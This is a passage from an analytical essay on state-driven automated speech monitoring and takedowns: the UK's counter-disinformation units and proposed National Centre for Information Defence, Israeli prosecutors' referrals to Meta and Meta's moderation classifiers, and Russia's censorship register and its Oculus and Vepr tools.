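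In February 2025 the press reported on the Counter Disinformation Data Platform, a new tool for the same team. It uses AI to find posts that officials may want to examine. Big Brother Watch's *Whitehall’s disinformation squad to use AI to identify “problematic” social media posts* (2025) gave the spending only as "millions of pounds". Campaigners predicted that ministers would use the tool against critics of Labour's policies.

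This was a prediction, and the group offered no example of the platform flagging a critic. The risk is that the government can easily change what the platform monitors. NSOIT's remit covers national security and public safety wherever ministers agree that false information poses a high risk to people in Britain. The same ministers keep the remit under review, so they could add a topic without asking Parliament. When the Army wanted to follow a new subject in 2020, soldiers had to type in new keywords and collect screenshots. On an automated platform, a new query can cover far more posts with little extra work, so the number of staff no longer limits how much the government can monitor.

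### The National Centre for Information Defence

On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would set up a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" information attacks by hostile states. He accused Russian agencies of running bots and fake websites and of copying the branding of 28 British organisations. The Cabinet Office is leading the early work, according to *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026).

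The case for a single body is reasonable, since several departments share the work and the Foreign Affairs Committee had recommended a centre in March. John Whittingdale, a committee member who defended the renamed NSOIT as a minister in 2023, welcomed the plan. According to UK Parliament's *Foreign Affairs Committee welcomes new centre to combat disinformation* (2026), his colleague Richard Foord wants Parliament to set up the centre by law and hold it to account. That accountability would have to be stronger than it was for the CDU, whose ministers also answered to Parliament but refused 31 times to give MPs basic figures.

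Critics and supporters agree that the announcement said too little. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the centre a "Ministry of Truth". Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, cited the record of the older units, including the military's monitoring of MPs. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, supports the plan but thinks Burnham should have said what the centre will not do, such as censor domestic speech, and that it was unwise to single out far-right narratives as an example. She led the short-lived American Disinformation Governance Board, which also started without a published charter. Pryce (2026), who also supports the plan, urged ministers in *It's the Networks, Stupid* to agree the centre's precise role quickly. Two months after the speech, ministers had still not defined it.

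*Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), by Alliance4Europe, a group that tracks influence campaigns, proposes writing the limit into the centre's method. The centre would act against fake accounts, cloned websites and paid amplification, and leave opinions alone. France's agency already works in a similar way. The proposed limit would have kept Davis's and Rankin's posts out of the files, since neither used a false identity.

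The proposal would not remove every mistake, because software that looks for coordination can flag sincere campaigners, as it did with the Quaker appeal for a ceasefire in Gaza. Foreign and domestic material is also hard to separate. Russia's Pravda network has republished more than 177,000 articles on its British sites since late 2024, and its fourth-largest source there is a Telegram channel branded with the name of the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson. A centre that follows the proposal would act against the copying network but not the channel, while one told to fight "narratives" could easily act against both.

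Alliance4Europe also says that governments already detect campaigns well enough and should focus on reacting faster. X had suspended only four of 279 fake accounts a month after a Russian operation began in Poland. But reacting faster leaves less time to discover that an account belongs to a real person.

The centre's mandate to "disrupt" makes such mistakes more serious. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research group, noted that France's agency has no explicit mandate for disruption. Britain has used sanctions, domain seizures and cyber operations against hostile networks, but ministers have not said which of these the centre could use. Williams-Dunning also noted that the offence of foreign interference has been hard to use because prosecutors must prove that a foreign power directed the conduct. Referring content to a platform requires no such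 proof, so officials who cannot meet the criminal standard may find referral easier.

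## Israel and Palestinian speech, from 2015 to the 2026 Iran war

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a *Haaretz* article that Language Log quoted in *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

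*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reported that no officer who knew Arabic had read the post. In colloquial Arabic the two phrases differ by one letter. The officers took the bulldozer as further evidence because attackers had used such vehicles before, although the man was a builder and had an obvious reason to stand next to one. They realised their mistake while questioning him and released him.

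### Prosecutors and classifiers

Palestinians are more likely to have a post removed than to be arrested for one, and the removal may result from a request by Israeli prosecutors or from the platform's own software. The State Attorney's Office, which runs public prosecutions in Israel, set up its Cyber Unit in 2015. The unit's staff look for posts that they believe break both Israeli criminal law and the platform's terms of service, and ask the platform to remove them. They told Israel's Supreme Court that they refer a post only when there is a further reason to, such as its severity or its potential to go viral. Most referrals concern terrorism and incitement to violence, but the unit also covers threats to children, certain public servants and the integrity of elections. Lawfare describes it as loosely modelled on units in Britain, France and other European countries.

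Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also removes posts without any request from a government. Its automated tools find more than 90 percent of the content it judges to break its rules before anyone reports it, according to company figures cited by Human Rights Watch. Meta does not tell users when a government has asked for a removal, so they cannot know whether their post was removed after such a request or on Meta's own initiative.

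In 2021 the Cyber Unit made 5,990 requests, about 90 percent of them to Facebook and Instagram, and platforms complied with 82 percent. Yet Meta reported restricting 291 items that year in response to Israeli government requests under local law. Most referrals do not appear in that figure because Meta handles them under its own rules. A removal under those rules applies worldwide, whereas a legal order normally blocks a post only in the country concerned.

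Officials classify most of this content as terrorism or incitement, so the disputes are seldom about whether a post is true. But the same referrals and classifiers can be used against alleged falsehoods, and Israeli ministers have not treated the two separately. In 2021 Defence Minister Benny Gantz asked executives from Facebook and TikTok to remove Palestinian content that Israel believed would incite violence or spread misinformation, according to QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices*. Israel's case is unusually well documented because outsiders have examined Meta's internal data on the conflict and whistleblowers have leaked records of the referrals.

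### Why the Supreme Court dismissed the petition

In November 2019 Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to declare the referrals unlawful. They argued that prosecutors were in effect deciding what people could publish, without a judge, a hearing or a law authorising it. The State Attorney's Office replied that the referrals were voluntary and left the decision to the platforms. It argued that the referrals had no governmental force and needed no authority from parliament.

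The court rejected the petition in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021) on 12 April 2021. But Deputy President Hanan Melcer, who wrote the main opinion, disagreed with the state and held that a referral is a governmental act that needs a legal basis. He reasoned that a prosecutor's office deals with the platforms repeatedly and can act against them in other ways, so its request carries more weight than a private person's complaint. He found the legal basis in the government's residual power, a general authority to act where no specific law applies, though that power cannot justify infringing a fundamental right.

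The petitioners thus had to prove an infringement, and Melcer found that they had not. They had not shown how much speech the referrals had suppressed, whether people or bots had written the posts, whether the writers lived in Israel, or whether the platforms decided independently. They had also failed to name the platforms, which could have answered the last question, as parties to the case. Melcer doubted that bots and avatars have human rights, according to the Library of Congress summary *Israel* (2021). President Esther Hayut agreed that the referrals were governmental acts but thought the gaps in the evidence prevented any ruling on the merits.

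The state should have kept much of the missing evidence. Melcer himself criticised the unit for not documenting the content it wanted removed, for publishing too little detail in its transparency reports and for not publishing its working procedure. People who did not know their posts had been referred could not come forward, and no one could identify them from the unit's records. The argument about bots is also incomplete, because free expression includes readers' right to receive information. Three years later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the American plaintiffs likewise failed because they had not established a link between an official's request and a platform's decision.

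Melcer recommended that the state consider detailed legislation and a body to review referrals afterwards, but he let the unit carry on in the meantime. Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'* (2021) objected that the decision left prosecutors to "continue operating in the shadows". Shadmy and Shany (2021) called it "significant yet deeply flawed".

### The Al Jazeera post

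Fighting broke out a month after the ruling. On 10 May 2021 a Facebook user in Egypt shared an Al Jazeera report of a threat from a spokesman for the Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, and added nothing of substance. Facebook removed the post after two human moderators reviewed it, according to Access Now's *The Oversight Board's decision on Palestine* (2021). They applied the company's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which bans listed groups from the platform and then also banned praise and support for them. Meta bases its list largely on American terrorist designations. The policy allowed news reporting, so the moderators had applied it wrongly.

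The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy advice does not. After the Board selected the case, Facebook restored the post and acknowledged its mistake.

In September 2021 the Oversight Board confirmed that the post should stay up, and recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when it used automation. Facebook had failed to answer the Board's questions about the alleged censorship of Palestinian activists, according to Arab News' *Facebook posts related to Israel, Palestinians must include 'bias' review* (2021). Meta then commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). The company says it had begun planning a review before the Board's recommendation, but BSR set out to answer the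 Board's question about bias.

### BSR's review of May 2021

Journalists often call the result an audit, though BSR stated in its disclaimer that it should not be considered one. BSR still had unusual access. Between September 2021 and April 2022, it interviewed Meta's staff and affected people on both sides, and analysed internal records of Arabic and Hebrew cases from Israel and Palestine. The records covered decisions by software and human reviewers, as well as individual removals and account restrictions.

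The findings BSR published in September 2022 show which language fared worse but not by how much, because they include no error rates. Meta did not know how common violating posts were in Israel or Palestine, so BSR could not compare actual enforcement with the correct level. BSR also judged the internal data too unreliable to publish in detail.

BSR's main finding was that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic content more than on Hebrew content, per user. This comparison allows for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but not for how often each group broke the rules, on which BSR acknowledged it had no data. Suppose that Meta removes 50 posts per thousand Arabic speakers and ten per thousand Hebrew speakers, and that one removal in ten is wrong in both languages. Arabic speakers would then face five wrong removals per thousand people and Hebrew speakers one, even though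 the decisions were equally accurate. The comparison therefore shows that Arabic speakers faced more errors per person, which matters whatever the cause, but not that the average decision about an Arabic post was less reliable.

BSR had separate reasons to suspect that it was. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and its systems proactively detected potentially violating content at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR also attributed part of that difference to American law on terrorist organisations. It thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, because the dialect is less common and the classifiers were trained on the decisions of reviewers who might not understand it, but it did not measure this. The dialect itself is not necessarily the obstacle, since the best system in the 2026 test of Arabic dialects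 did better on Palestinian than on Moroccan Arabic.

Human reviewers had a similar problem. Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to Arabic speakers from elsewhere, while Hebrew reviewers nearly always knew both the language and the country. Cases rose to as much as ten times the normal number on peak days, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

Wrong removals also had lasting effects on users' accounts. When Meta removed a post, it could add a strike to the user's account, and strikes could make the account harder to find or push its posts down other people's feeds. Users built up "false" strikes for posts that had broken no rule, and Meta cancelled these only after a successful appeal. Meta told users when their accounts became harder to find but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts, so a journalist could lose much of her audience during a war without knowing why.

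A worker at one of Meta's contractors, rather than a classifier, blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. The worker was using an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags, which removed posts with the tag from search results. Most people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers on 7 May. Meta learned of the block on 11 May and published an explanation the next day. BSR blamed a lack of oversight and recommended that Meta's own employees approve new keywords.

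BSR also found under-enforcement, particularly in Hebrew, because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and moderators in the preceding weeks. People outside the company told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used Meta's WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists. In Arabic, Meta missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Meta did not count antisemitic posts separately from other hate speech, so it could not tell whether they had increased. BSR also found from individual files that Meta had wrongly removed posts and restricted accounts belonging to Israelis.

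BSR found unintentional bias in how Meta's policies affected Palestinians, but no intentional bias. Hamas governs Gaza, and Meta's policy on dangerous organisations made no exception for praising a listed group for its work as a government, so a Gazan who praised the authorities for repairing a water main could break the rule. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had left Israeli violent extremist groups off its list.

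The review dealt almost entirely with Meta's own enforcement. BSR did not estimate how many of the wrongly removed posts the Cyber Unit had referred, but it recommended that Meta publish the number of such referrals it received from governments.

### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta (2025) counted 16 of them as fully implemented by June 2025. Meta counts a recommendation as "complete" even if it has implemented only part of what it promised, so the figure is generous.

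Meta's most useful changes were to its rules. In January 2024 the company replaced its ban on "praise" of listed groups with a narrower ban on "glorification", according to Meta (2024). It also allowed more discussion of topics such as elections and human rights, and stopped giving strikes for unclear references to certain attacks and ideologies. That July it relaxed its treatment of *shaheed*, an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr", which Palestinians also use for civilians killed in the conflict. Complaints about removals involving the word then fell considerably, according to *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), which analyses cases collected by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. The fall is what one would expect from the change, but it is weak evidence because the collection includes only 17 such cases.

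Meta did not launch a system for sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to know the dialect until November 2024, more than a year into the next war. By then, it no longer listed work on Hebrew classifiers among its unfinished recommendations. But Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that some of its tools still lacked enough Hebrew data to work well in October 2023. A year later, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 complained in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still over-moderating posts about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts spread.

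Meta abandoned its work on counting hate speech by target group, citing limited resources, so it still cannot report how much hate speech is antisemitic or Islamophobic. It promised in 2021 to be more open about government requests, but in December 2025 it was still "developing consistent and reliable systems" for counting the posts it removed in response to those requests.

### Lower thresholds from October 2023

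On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people. Israel's military campaign in Gaza had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December, according to the health ministry there. Violent posts increased sharply on Meta's platforms, and the company lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the Oversight Board that the lower thresholds applied to content from both Israel and Gaza, in every language.

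The company treated comments on Instagram less evenly. Its filters had required a score of 80 percent before suppressing a comment as hostile, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Managers lowered the threshold to 40 percent across several parts of the region, then to 25 percent in the Palestinian territories alone when hostile comments kept coming from there. Muslim employees protested in an internal forum. A spokesperson said more of the comments from the territories broke the company's rules.

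That argument is partly reasonable, because a higher base rate makes any given flag more likely to be right. But the lower threshold also applied to everyone there who wrote angrily without breaking a rule, and the *Journal* reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. Around the same time, Instagram's software translated some profiles containing the word "Palestinian", a flag emoji and the Arabic for "praise be to God" as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta apologised and blamed a bug.

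In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after an apparent strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. A classifier removed it for graphic violence. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal without anyone having looked at the video, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules banned. It said the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs had been visible, because the user had shared it to raise awareness, and it restored the video with a warning screen.

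In *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the Board ruled that the removal had violated Meta's own policies and thought the lower threshold might have contributed. However, if the classifier's score was as high as Meta indicated, the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. The appeal was also of little use because it relied on a classifier's score, and the user could not have a person consider the post's purpose. By 11 December, Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds.

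Israelis lost important footage too. Facebook removed a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, because its rules banned footage that identified victims during the attack. The Board accepted the original rule, which protected hostages' safety and dignity, but said Meta should have been quicker to allow such videos when people shared them to raise awareness. From about 20 October, Meta allowed them only from accounts on a special list, and other users had to wait until 16 November.

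Meta did apply one lesson from 2021 by withholding the usual strikes against accounts when its software removed copies of videos that specialist staff had judged broke its rules. This limited the damage to an account when the original judgement was wrong, though the post was still removed.

Two large collections of complaints give some idea of what went wrong, but neither provides an error rate. Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples in English, Arabic and Hebrew, inviting all viewpoints, and documented 1,050 cases from October and November 2023 that it considered unjustified suppression. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians, but the organisation warned that the cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of suppression.

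Meta cited its spam policy more often than any other in these cases, including for comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". Many people sincerely repeating the same slogan probably resemble a spam campaign to software. Meta also removed pictures of fully clothed dead Palestinians, citing nudity. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal function was missing or broken. Meta admitted that its temporary measures could limit "harmless or even helpful content", but denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice.

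7amleh's 3,520 cases cover a longer period. Meta admitted wrongly removing content in 14 of them, or 0.8 percent, before 7 October 2023 and in 248, or 23 percent, afterwards. Some of this increase may have occurred because 7amleh pursued stronger cases or Meta answered more candidly. Cristiano's figures for restored cases are also inconsistent, with 926 in total but only 347 in the before-and-after comparison. Cristiano calls the pattern an intentional erasure of Palestinians, but complaints from people who believe Meta wronged them cannot establish intent. BSR, which could question Meta's staff, found no evidence of intent in 2021.

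### The referrals and the 94 percent

Israeli prosecutors stepped up their referrals while Meta was lowering its thresholds. Between the attack and 14 November 2023, they sent 9,500 requests to the major platforms, nearly 60 percent of them to Meta. They averaged 250 requests a day, compared with 16 a day in 2021. An Israeli official put the platforms' compliance at 94 percent.

In April 2025 Drop Site News published *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*, based on internal Meta data that whistleblowers provided and company sources confirmed. It reported that Meta had removed more than 90,000 posts at Israel's request. The compliance rate was also 94 percent, but this figure covers only Meta.

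| Period | Volume | Reported compliance | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,990 requests | 82% | All |
| 7 October to 14 November 2023 | 9,500 requests | 94% | All |
| 7 October 2023 to early 2025 | More than 90,000 posts removed | 94% | Meta only |

The volumes are hard to compare because it is unclear whether the official counts refer to requests or posts, and each request in the leaked data linked to 15 posts on average.

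Every Israeli request to Meta in the leaked data used the same complaint text. It described the October attack, cited sections of Israel's counterterrorism and privacy laws, and added that the attached links also violated Facebook's rules. According to Drop Site's sources, none of the requests explained what was wrong with a particular post. A prosecutor may have examined each link before attaching it, but the standard text gave Meta no reasoning it could check. The letters also didn't attempt the case-by-case justification that international law requires of a state.

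Drop Site reported that Meta removed the posts in an average of 30 seconds, and Drop Site's sources said that no human reviewed them first. The complaint text said that the links contained videos, and most videos take longer than 30 seconds to watch.

Meta (2025) strongly disagreed with the allegations and said it does not remove content "simply because someone tells us to". It first checks whether a post violates its policies and, if it does not, carries out a legal review and then considers human rights. Removals can still be very quick under this process, because a post that Meta's software or staff judge to violate its policies never reaches the later stages.

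A compliance rate measures how often Meta did what Israel asked. Suppose the prosecutors send 100 posts, of which 60 break Meta's rules. A careful reviewer would remove those 60, while one who approves almost every request might remove 94, including at least 34 that broke no rule. If 94 of the posts broke the rules, a careful reviewer would also remove 94, all of them correctly. An independent reviewer would have to examine a sample of the posts to tell these situations apart.

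Meta's rules banned a good deal of peaceful political speech, so a decision that applied them correctly could still wrongfully restrict speech under human rights law. Twitter, by contrast, had found no breach in more than half of the British unit's referrals, though the companies, topics and rules were different.

In the leaked data, 21.1 percent of Israel's requests concerned users in Egypt, 16.6 percent users in Jordan, 15.6 percent users in Palestine and only 1.3 percent users in Israel. By comparison, 95 percent of Brazil's requests and 63 percent of Malaysia's concerned content from their own countries. Israeli police had arrested or questioned at least 170 Palestinians over online expression by 17 October 2023. They cannot arrest users in Egypt, but a referral under Meta's rules can get those users' posts removed worldwide.

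Drop Site went further than its evidence when it wrote that Israel had "directly orchestrated" the wider crackdown. Drop Site estimated that Meta's expanded automation had removed, banned or suppressed another 38.8 million posts since late 2023. The posts that Meta removed at Israel's request equal about 0.2 percent of that. Insiders at Meta argued that the referrals still influenced the automated moderation, because Meta used its decisions on them to train the software. If so, a wrong decision could affect similar posts long afterwards. The published figures do not show how many automated removals resulted from this training.

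Israel has another channel to Meta in Jordana Cutler, the company's policy director for Israel and a former adviser to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Intercept (2024), Palestinians have no equivalent post, and a single director covers the rest of the Middle East and North Africa. Drop Site reported that in March 2025 Cutler told employees to look for content about Ghassan Kanafani, a Palestinian novelist killed in 1972. He had been a spokesman for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which became a designated terrorist group more than 25 years after his death. Meta rejected the accusations that its staff were biased.

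### Posts about the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of their war with Iran in 2026. Israeli prosecutors then asked Meta to remove posts mourning him, according to company records described in The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*. They also flagged posts supporting Iran's retaliatory attacks and Iranian accounts that shared military analysis and propaganda. Some requests repeated language about the Hamas attack that prosecutors had used during the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said this suggested the prosecutors did not expect anyone to review the requests carefully.

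Many of these requests had a basis in Meta's rules. The company lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a dangerous organisation, so users who applaud the Guards' missile strikes may break the rules, while users who applaud Israeli or American strikes do not. Even if classifiers and reviewers applied this policy without error, it would restrict one side's supporters more than the other's.

Other requests had little to do with Iran. Prosecutors asked Meta to remove posts expressing outrage that Itamar Ben-Gvir, a far-right Israeli minister, had stormed the Al-Aqsa compound. They also objected to criticism of Israel's claim that its closure of the mosque was connected to the war. Criticizing a minister, even angrily, is ordinary political speech protected by international law.

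In some cases the prosecutors claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it was illegal in Israel. In the Supreme Court case, the State Attorney's Office had said it referred posts that appeared to break both Israeli criminal law and the platform's terms. If the office no longer requires that a post appear illegal, this is mission creep by its own earlier account. The records do not show whether it has dropped that requirement, because prosecutors may have thought a post illegal without writing it down.

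Meta granted some of the requests but would not tell The Intercept how many. Spokesperson Daniel Roberts said anyone can report content and the company judges it by the same policies regardless of who reports it. He called it "wrong and irresponsible" to suggest that the requests were unusual or improper. Israel's Ministry of Justice did not respond to The Intercept. The State Attorney's Office says on its website that it submits complaints on behalf of the security agencies about content that is illegal or promotes terrorism.

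Israel also lobbied Meta for a blanket restriction on images of war damage inside Israel, according to one source familiar with the matter. The restriction would resemble the military censorship that already requires Israeli journalists to get approval before showing where weapons have landed. Such a restriction has a security rationale, because pictures of an impact can help an enemy correct its aim. But the images would be authentic, and a platform-wide rule would cover residents who post video of their own streets as well as people abroad who share it. As of The Intercept's report, Meta had declined to adopt the rule, according to the same source. The company did not answer questions about the request.

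## Russia's automated search for "fakes" about the war, from 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the communications regulator Roskomnadzor told news outlets to use only official Russian sources when reporting on the "special military operation". Two days later, prosecutors demanded the blocking of reports that described shelled cities or dead civilians, or that called the operation an invasion or a war. On 4 March both houses of parliament passed new laws on speech about the army, and President Vladimir Putin signed them the same day. These dates come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), the main international ruling on the laws.

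One law made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the motive was political hatred. Another introduced fines for "discrediting" the army. According to the people who brought the case, the justice ministry advised in June 2022 that stating a fact could count as a "fake" and voicing a negative opinion could count as discrediting. Together the laws could cover almost any criticism of the war, so the search for such posts is deliberate repression.

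### The register of banned content

Roskomnadzor can order Russian internet providers to block a page, whereas Israeli prosecutors need Meta's agreement to get a post removed. Lawmakers began to widen and simplify blocking in 2012, according to *Блокировки интернет-ресурсов как инструмент политической цензуры* (2022), a report by the Russian rights monitor OVD-Info. Staff at a Roskomnadzor subsidiary, the Main Radio Frequency Center, look for banned content and enter it in a state register. Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* lists the older categories of banned content as drugs, suicide, gambling and child abuse material. After the invasion, the Center added "fakes" about the war. The Center had about 5,000 employees and a 2022 budget of 20.5 billion rubles (about $280 million).

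Most public knowledge of the Center comes from a leak. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, Belarusian hackers who oppose their own government and Russia's war, announced they had copied more than two terabytes of its files and emails. The Center confirmed the attack but said the hackers had not reached classified information. The files included dossiers on several of the exiled Russian outlets that reported on the leak, including Meduza. These outlets are hardly neutral, but they quote the documents at length, and the Center later confirmed that one of the main tools they described exists.

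Extending the register to the war was mission creep carried out openly and by law. The emails show an earlier, less open kind, in which officials chose a target first and then looked for a rule to use against it. In December 2020 an employee asked colleagues to find out whether they could restrict two investigative outlets, The Project and Open Media. Two hours later a department head suggested that the outlets had described methods of suicide, according to The Agency's *The Largest Hack of Russian Censorship* (2023). One of the articles he cited mentioned an Interior Ministry general who had jumped from a sixth-floor window. The Agency thinks he meant this passage, which the outlet had taken from an official statement. Officials discussed using the same grounds against six websites in March 2021. Roskomnadzor blocked The Project in October 2021 for a different reason, its designation as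 an "undesirable" organisation.

### From a post to a prison sentence

The Center's monitoring system automatically searches VKontakte, a Russian social network, for "fakes" about the war, which could include an April 2022 post saying that Russian soldiers had killed civilians in Bucha. An employee then checks what the system finds. *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), by IStories, another exiled investigative outlet, gives the most detailed account of the next steps, as applied to news media. The software creates a "card" for each suspected violation, which an operator confirms or rejects. Confirmed cards go to the Center's experts and then to Roskomnadzor. One new analyst reported processing at least 100 cards a day, which would leave her less than five minutes for each even if she did nothing else.

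Once the violation is in the register, the author receives a letter demanding removal. If the text stays up, Roskomnadzor blocks the page or the whole website. Employees also forward some of the war posts to the Prosecutor General's Office through an internal messaging app. The app had about 1,000 users in July 2022, many of them in the police and other security bodies.

In March and April 2022, the documentary filmmaker Vsevolod Korolev wrote on social media that 10,000 people had died in Mariupol and that those who doubted Russian responsibility for Bucha were naive. Investigators charged him in July. A court in St Petersburg sentenced him to three years in prison in March 2024, and an appeal court raised this to seven. It is unclear whether the Center's software found his posts. Informers also supply cases. One woman's husband reported her to the police for sharing anti-war material within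 the family.

At the trial of the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza, the judges relied on a document from the army's own General Staff to rule that his accusations against the army were false. In it, the General Staff said that Russia was not at war with Ukraine and had used no prohibited methods.

According to *State control over information and media*, a review by the European Union's asylum agency, the Russian authorities acknowledged in February and March 2024 that their "special military operation" had become a war. By then courts had punished many people for using the word, and had fined a man for a row of asterisks on his car window that matched the letters of "No to war" in Russian.

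By May 2024 OVD-Info had counted 296 criminal cases under the law on "fakes" and 9,495 administrative cases over anti-war speech, most of them for discrediting the army. The Center had logged 169,000 "fakes" in the first eight and a half months alone, so very few flagged posts can have led to a criminal charge.

### Tools in use and tools on paper

Some reports on the leak treated the Center's plans as if they were working systems. The evidence differs from tool to tool:

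| Tool | Purpose | Status in the leaked files | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword systems | Find war "fakes" and calls to protest | In daily use | None needed |
| Brand Analytics | Collect posts about Putin and the war | In regular use | None needed |
| Oculus | Recognise banned images and video | In training | Launch confirmed in February 2023 |
| Vepr | Predict which topics will cause unrest | Planned | Reported in testing in February 2023 |
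| Clean Internet | Check search results; run fake accounts | Search checks in use, fake accounts planned | No confirmation that the fake accounts started |

Brand Analytics is a commercial product that companies use to track what customers say about them. The Center's search terms included "Putler", "bald dwarf" and, in posts about Putin, the word "palace", according to IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023). Staff also compiled spreadsheets of posts about the president's "critical" state of health, each with 50 to 1,400 entries. The Agency found that some entries had nothing to do with his health and were instead reports of Putin giving awards to doctors or summaries of his remarks about medicine.

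Censorship also made the monitoring harder. In late summer 2022, the Center cut its reports on criticism of Putin from daily to weekly because Roskomnadzor had blocked so many of the places where people criticised him.

Oculus searches images and video. According to Meduza, its training labels include the president as a crab, a moth, Hitler or a vampire, and in a dumpster. The crab and the moth refer to nicknames for Putin. The developers used photographs of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, past protests and an alternative Russian flag to help the system recognise calls for disorder. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, the Center expanded the specification to include insults to the president and support for overthrowing the government.

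IStories had found no evidence that Oculus was running when it published its findings on 8 February 2023. Five days later, the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that it was. A representative of the Center said it was working "at full scale", after tests in December and integration with other tools in January, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus*. The developers aimed for Oculus to check more than 200,000 images a day. Employees had previously checked up to 106 images and 101 videos a day by hand, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Launches Web Crawler for Anti-Putin Memes, Banned Content*. The Center had offered 57.7 million rubles, about $783,000, for the work.

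That confirms the launch but is little evidence of how well Oculus works. Experts had said nobody could build such a complex system in a few months at that price. When the Center's managers demonstrated a prototype in February 2022, it recognised cut wrists, banned symbols and a masked person, but they showed no results for protests. If the finished version wrongly flagged only one image in 100, it would produce 2,000 false positives a day. Rejecting them would take 20 people working at the new analyst's pace of 100 cards a day.

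The specification for Oculus also covers images that make LGBT people look attractive and images of people who "don't correspond to the traditional image of a man and a woman". Its examples are men wearing make-up and women with masculine faces. These labels involve no factual claims and have no direct connection with the war. But the government presents the war as a defence of traditional values, and in October 2022 lawmakers voted to extend the ban on "gay propaganda" from material for children to material for all ages, as DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* explains. A classifier trained on such labels could flag an actor in stage make-up. Officials can also enforce the ban without software. The journalist Ksenia Sobchak deleted an interview with a gay singer after Roskomnadzor flagged it as propaganda, The Moscow Times reported, and there is no sign that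 Oculus was involved.

Vepr ("wild boar") is more ambitious. It is meant to find "points of information tension", publications that could provoke a public reaction, and forecast whether they will grow into a threat. The Center's 101 topics for it include civilian deaths, Russian losses, soldiers who refuse to fight, criticism of schools, hospitals and the environment, the cowardice of modern Cossacks, and any mention of Roskomnadzor. In the technical documents, the planners justified this breadth by pointing to the 1980s, when they believed neglected grievances had grown quickly and shaken the Soviet state.

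Reports differ on when Vepr was due to start. Meduza gives July 2023, and IStories gives the end of 2024. IPI's *Roskomnadzor automates tracking of “extremism” and “fake news” with new surveillance systems*, a press freedom alert that cites *Vedomosti*, says Roskomnadzor was testing Vepr in February 2023 and planned to use it later that year. These dates don't show that Vepr ever went into full service. A machine learning expert who had attended the Center's conferences told IStories that a coin toss would be more reliable than Vepr's predictions, and called the Center's AI plans "a great excuse to steal from the budget".

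Sources use the name "Clean Internet" for at least two things. IStories describes an existing system for checking Yandex search results, which the Center merged with its social media monitoring in 2022. The Agency quotes plans for a "bot farm" of the same name, due to start in May 2023, which would create fake accounts realistic enough to survive for a month in closed groups and three months in public ones. DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* says the accounts would spread official content, while Meduza says they would gather information. The requirements quoted by The Agency allow for both, since the accounts were to publish posts and comments and to join closed groups.

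### How often the software was right

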